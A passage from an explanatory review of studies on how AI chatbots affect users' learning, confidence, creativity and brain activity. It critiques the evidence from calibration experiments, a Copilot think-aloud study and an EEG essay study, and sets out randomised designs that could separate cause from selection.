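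By contrast, Maier and colleagues found no overconfidence in their fraction experiment. Participants predicted how many of the six problems on the final test they would solve without AI. On average, those who had practised without AI solved 0.93 more problems than they predicted, and those who had practised with the assistant alone solved 0.53 more. Differences among the experiment's five groups were not significant overall. Comparing only these two groups would give a barely significant difference, but choosing one pair after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. AUCs were also similar, at 75% without AI and 70% with the assistant.

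The two experiments' results may differ because Fernandes and colleagues asked people to judge work they had done with GPT-4o, while Maier and colleagues asked people to judge what they could do alone. Someone can overrate a chatbot without overrating their own ability with fractions. Question difficulty is a less likely explanation, because people answered roughly the same share of questions correctly in both experiments.

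Besides overestimating their scores with a model, people can overestimate how much they have learned, as students in the Turkish school trial did. Shaw and Nave also found that access to an assistant raised people's confidence even though the assistant was often wrong.

Good calibration is useful because a person who knows an answer is doubtful can check it before acting on it. But a person can be well calibrated without any understanding of the subject. Someone who copies every answer from a chatbot that is right 65% of the time, and reports 65% confidence in each, is perfectly calibrated.

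### Watching programmers work

Observers can pick up some of the thinking that logs don't record. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), 20 students with Python experience each solved two programming problems with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4.1, and two without it. Half started with Copilot. The students thought aloud while the researchers recorded their voices and screens.

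The researchers looked for creative moments, such as suddenly seeing how to solve a problem or why a program fails. They noted each time a participant expressed an "aha" reaction, and every five minutes a pop-up asked whether the participant had had such a moment. When the researchers' notes and the participant's answer differed, they checked the recording or raised it in an interview. They kept only the moments that both the researchers and the participant confirmed.

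Participants had significantly fewer creative moments with Copilot, and spent less time coming up with ideas. But their solutions were more often fully correct, at 32 of 40 compared with 18 of 40 without Copilot. The Copilot solutions were more alike than those written without it on problems that called for an efficient algorithm, but about as varied on problems that involved designing an application.

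The fall in creative moments depends partly on how the researchers defined them. To tell an insight from a memory, they looked for signs that the participant had been stuck, then suddenly saw the answer and was pleased. A programmer who gets help before getting stuck is unlikely to show all these signs, even if she learns something from the reply. Sessions with Copilot were also about 20% shorter in total, which left less time for insights.

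Participants working without Copilot couldn't search the web or read documentation, so they may have struggled with details that programmers normally look up. The difference could be smaller if they had those resources.

A creative moment also doesn't prove that someone has learned. Saghi and colleagues note that an idea can feel like an insight without being right or new. They didn't test participants later, so nobody knows whether those who had more insights were better at solving the next problem.

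The recordings are more convincing as evidence of what people did with Copilot's output. Sixteen participants had Copilot write most of their code, and 11 of them then examined it by hand to check its quality and whether it followed the approach they had in mind. One said he "never" trusted the model and tried its code on different examples. In a conversation log, these people might appear to have simply accepted the answer.

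People thinking aloud can't voice every thought, and they may work differently when they know someone is listening. The recordings are also slow to analyse. Saghi and colleagues coded 2,591 actions from 20 people, while a model can label hundreds of thousands of messages. A researcher could combine the two methods by recording a small group thinking aloud, labelling the same people's chat messages, and measuring how much of their thinking the labels missed.

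### Recording brain activity

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues at MIT tried to observe thinking more directly with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Fifty-four people wrote short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third had no tools.

The researchers measured connectivity, or how closely signals from different parts of the scalp were related. It was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

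Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than people who had written without tools in earlier sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a lasting harm from relying on the model.

Practice could be a simpler explanation for the difference in the fourth session. People who gave up ChatGPT were writing without tools for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so several times. Also, only a small part of an already small group made each type of switch.

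In a published comment on the study, Stankovic and colleagues praise the dataset but recommend more cautious conclusions. They criticise the sample size, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in how the results were reported, and say the analysis would be hard to reproduce. On the project's website, Kosmyna's team asks journalists not to claim that the study shows AI makes people stupid or damages their brains, but this request doesn't address the technical criticisms.

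Even a larger study would have trouble linking brain connectivity to reasoning. Composing, reading and pasting text are different activities, so we should expect different brain signals from people who do them in different proportions. Weaker connectivity doesn't show that someone learned less, and it can't show whether the writer was weighing an argument or choosing a synonym.

The quotation test is easier to interpret than the EEG. People who hadn't composed their sentences mostly couldn't remember them, which supports the idea that they had handed over much of the writing. But the test didn't measure whether participants understood their essay's argument. Asking them to defend its main claim against a new objection would have tested that.

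### Why people who ask for hints may do better

In most of these studies, people chose how to work with the model. This creates the same problem as comparing students who asked for answers with those who asked for hints in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because better students may be more likely to ask for hints.

Suppose 100 strong students would score 80% on a test and 100 weaker students would score 50%, whatever help they get beforehand. Most of the strong students ask a chatbot for hints, and most of the weaker ones ask for answers.

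| | Strong students (score 80%) | Weaker students (score 50%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for hints | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| Ask for answers | 20 | 80 | 56% |

Students who asked for hints score 18 points higher, although in this example hints have no effect at all.

Chen and colleagues labelled the chatbot's replies as well as the users' messages, and counted a reply as scaffolding if it left some of the work to the user. In conversations with at least one scaffolding reply, the share of constructive messages was 1 to 7 percentage points higher. But people who were already engaged also tended to get more scaffolding, so here too the influence may run in both directions.

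Feedback, one type of scaffolding, was strongly associated with constructive messages, partly because of how feedback is defined. A reply counts as feedback only if it evaluates something the user has already tried or said, so we would expect this association even if feedback had no effect.

Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by accounting for the user's previous message. Explanations still predicted a constructive next message, with odds 2.9 times as high if the previous message was passive and 1.7 times as high if it was constructive. This is better evidence, but two people who both write "OK, got it" can differ greatly in curiosity and knowledge, and the chatbot's reply may depend on other things they said earlier.

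Questions from the chatbot had weaker or negative associations with constructive messages. A chatbot may ask more questions when a user has said very little, so these results don't show that asking questions discourages thought, or that tutoring benchmarks are wrong to reward guiding questions.

### Experiments that would separate the two

The simplest solution is to assign the help at random, as some school trials have done. In the example, each group would then contain about 50 strong and 50 weaker students and average about 65%, correctly showing that the hints had no effect.

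Researchers can also randomise whether people must give their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, as Trattner proposes, and test everyone later without the chatbot. The comparison should include people who typed nonsense to unlock the answer, because dropping them would again select the more motivated students.

If people scored higher after answering first, that wouldn't show whether they had benefited from recalling what they knew, spending longer on the problem, or not seeing someone else's answer first. Trattner warns against assuming that requiring people to act makes them feel more in control. He cites an experiment by Liao and Sundar (2026) in which allowing or requiring people to verify a misleading assistant's claims reduced their trust in it but had no detectable effect on how much agency they felt.

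A third group could help identify the cause. Its members would wait about as long as people usually take to write an attempt, then see the answer without having to write anything. If they did as well on the later test as people who had to write an attempt first, the extra time would probably explain the benefit. If they did worse, the attempt itself probably mattered.

Forcing people to use hints may be impractical in a general chatbot, but researchers could randomly encourage some users to ask for them. Provided the encouragement affects scores only by changing how many people use hints, and doesn't put anyone off using them, the effect of using hints is:

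effect = (average score with encouragement − average score without) / (share using hints with encouragement − share using hints without)

Suppose encouraging people to use hints raises the share who use them from 40% to 60% and the average score from 64% to 66%. Dividing the 2-point gain by the 0.2 increase in use gives an estimated effect of 10 points for the people who used hints because of the encouragement. If the encouragement also made people concentrate harder, as the feedback messages from Maier and colleagues may have done, this estimate would be too high.

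Chatbot companies could run a similar experiment at a much larger scale with users who agree to take part. When someone asked for help with a problem, the chatbot would randomly give either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation. The company could then use the logs to check whether explanations lead people to write more constructive messages. It couldn't tell from the logs whether Maya, who worked on paper and typed nothing, had learned more than Leo. To find that out, it would have to invite both back for a short test without the chatbot.
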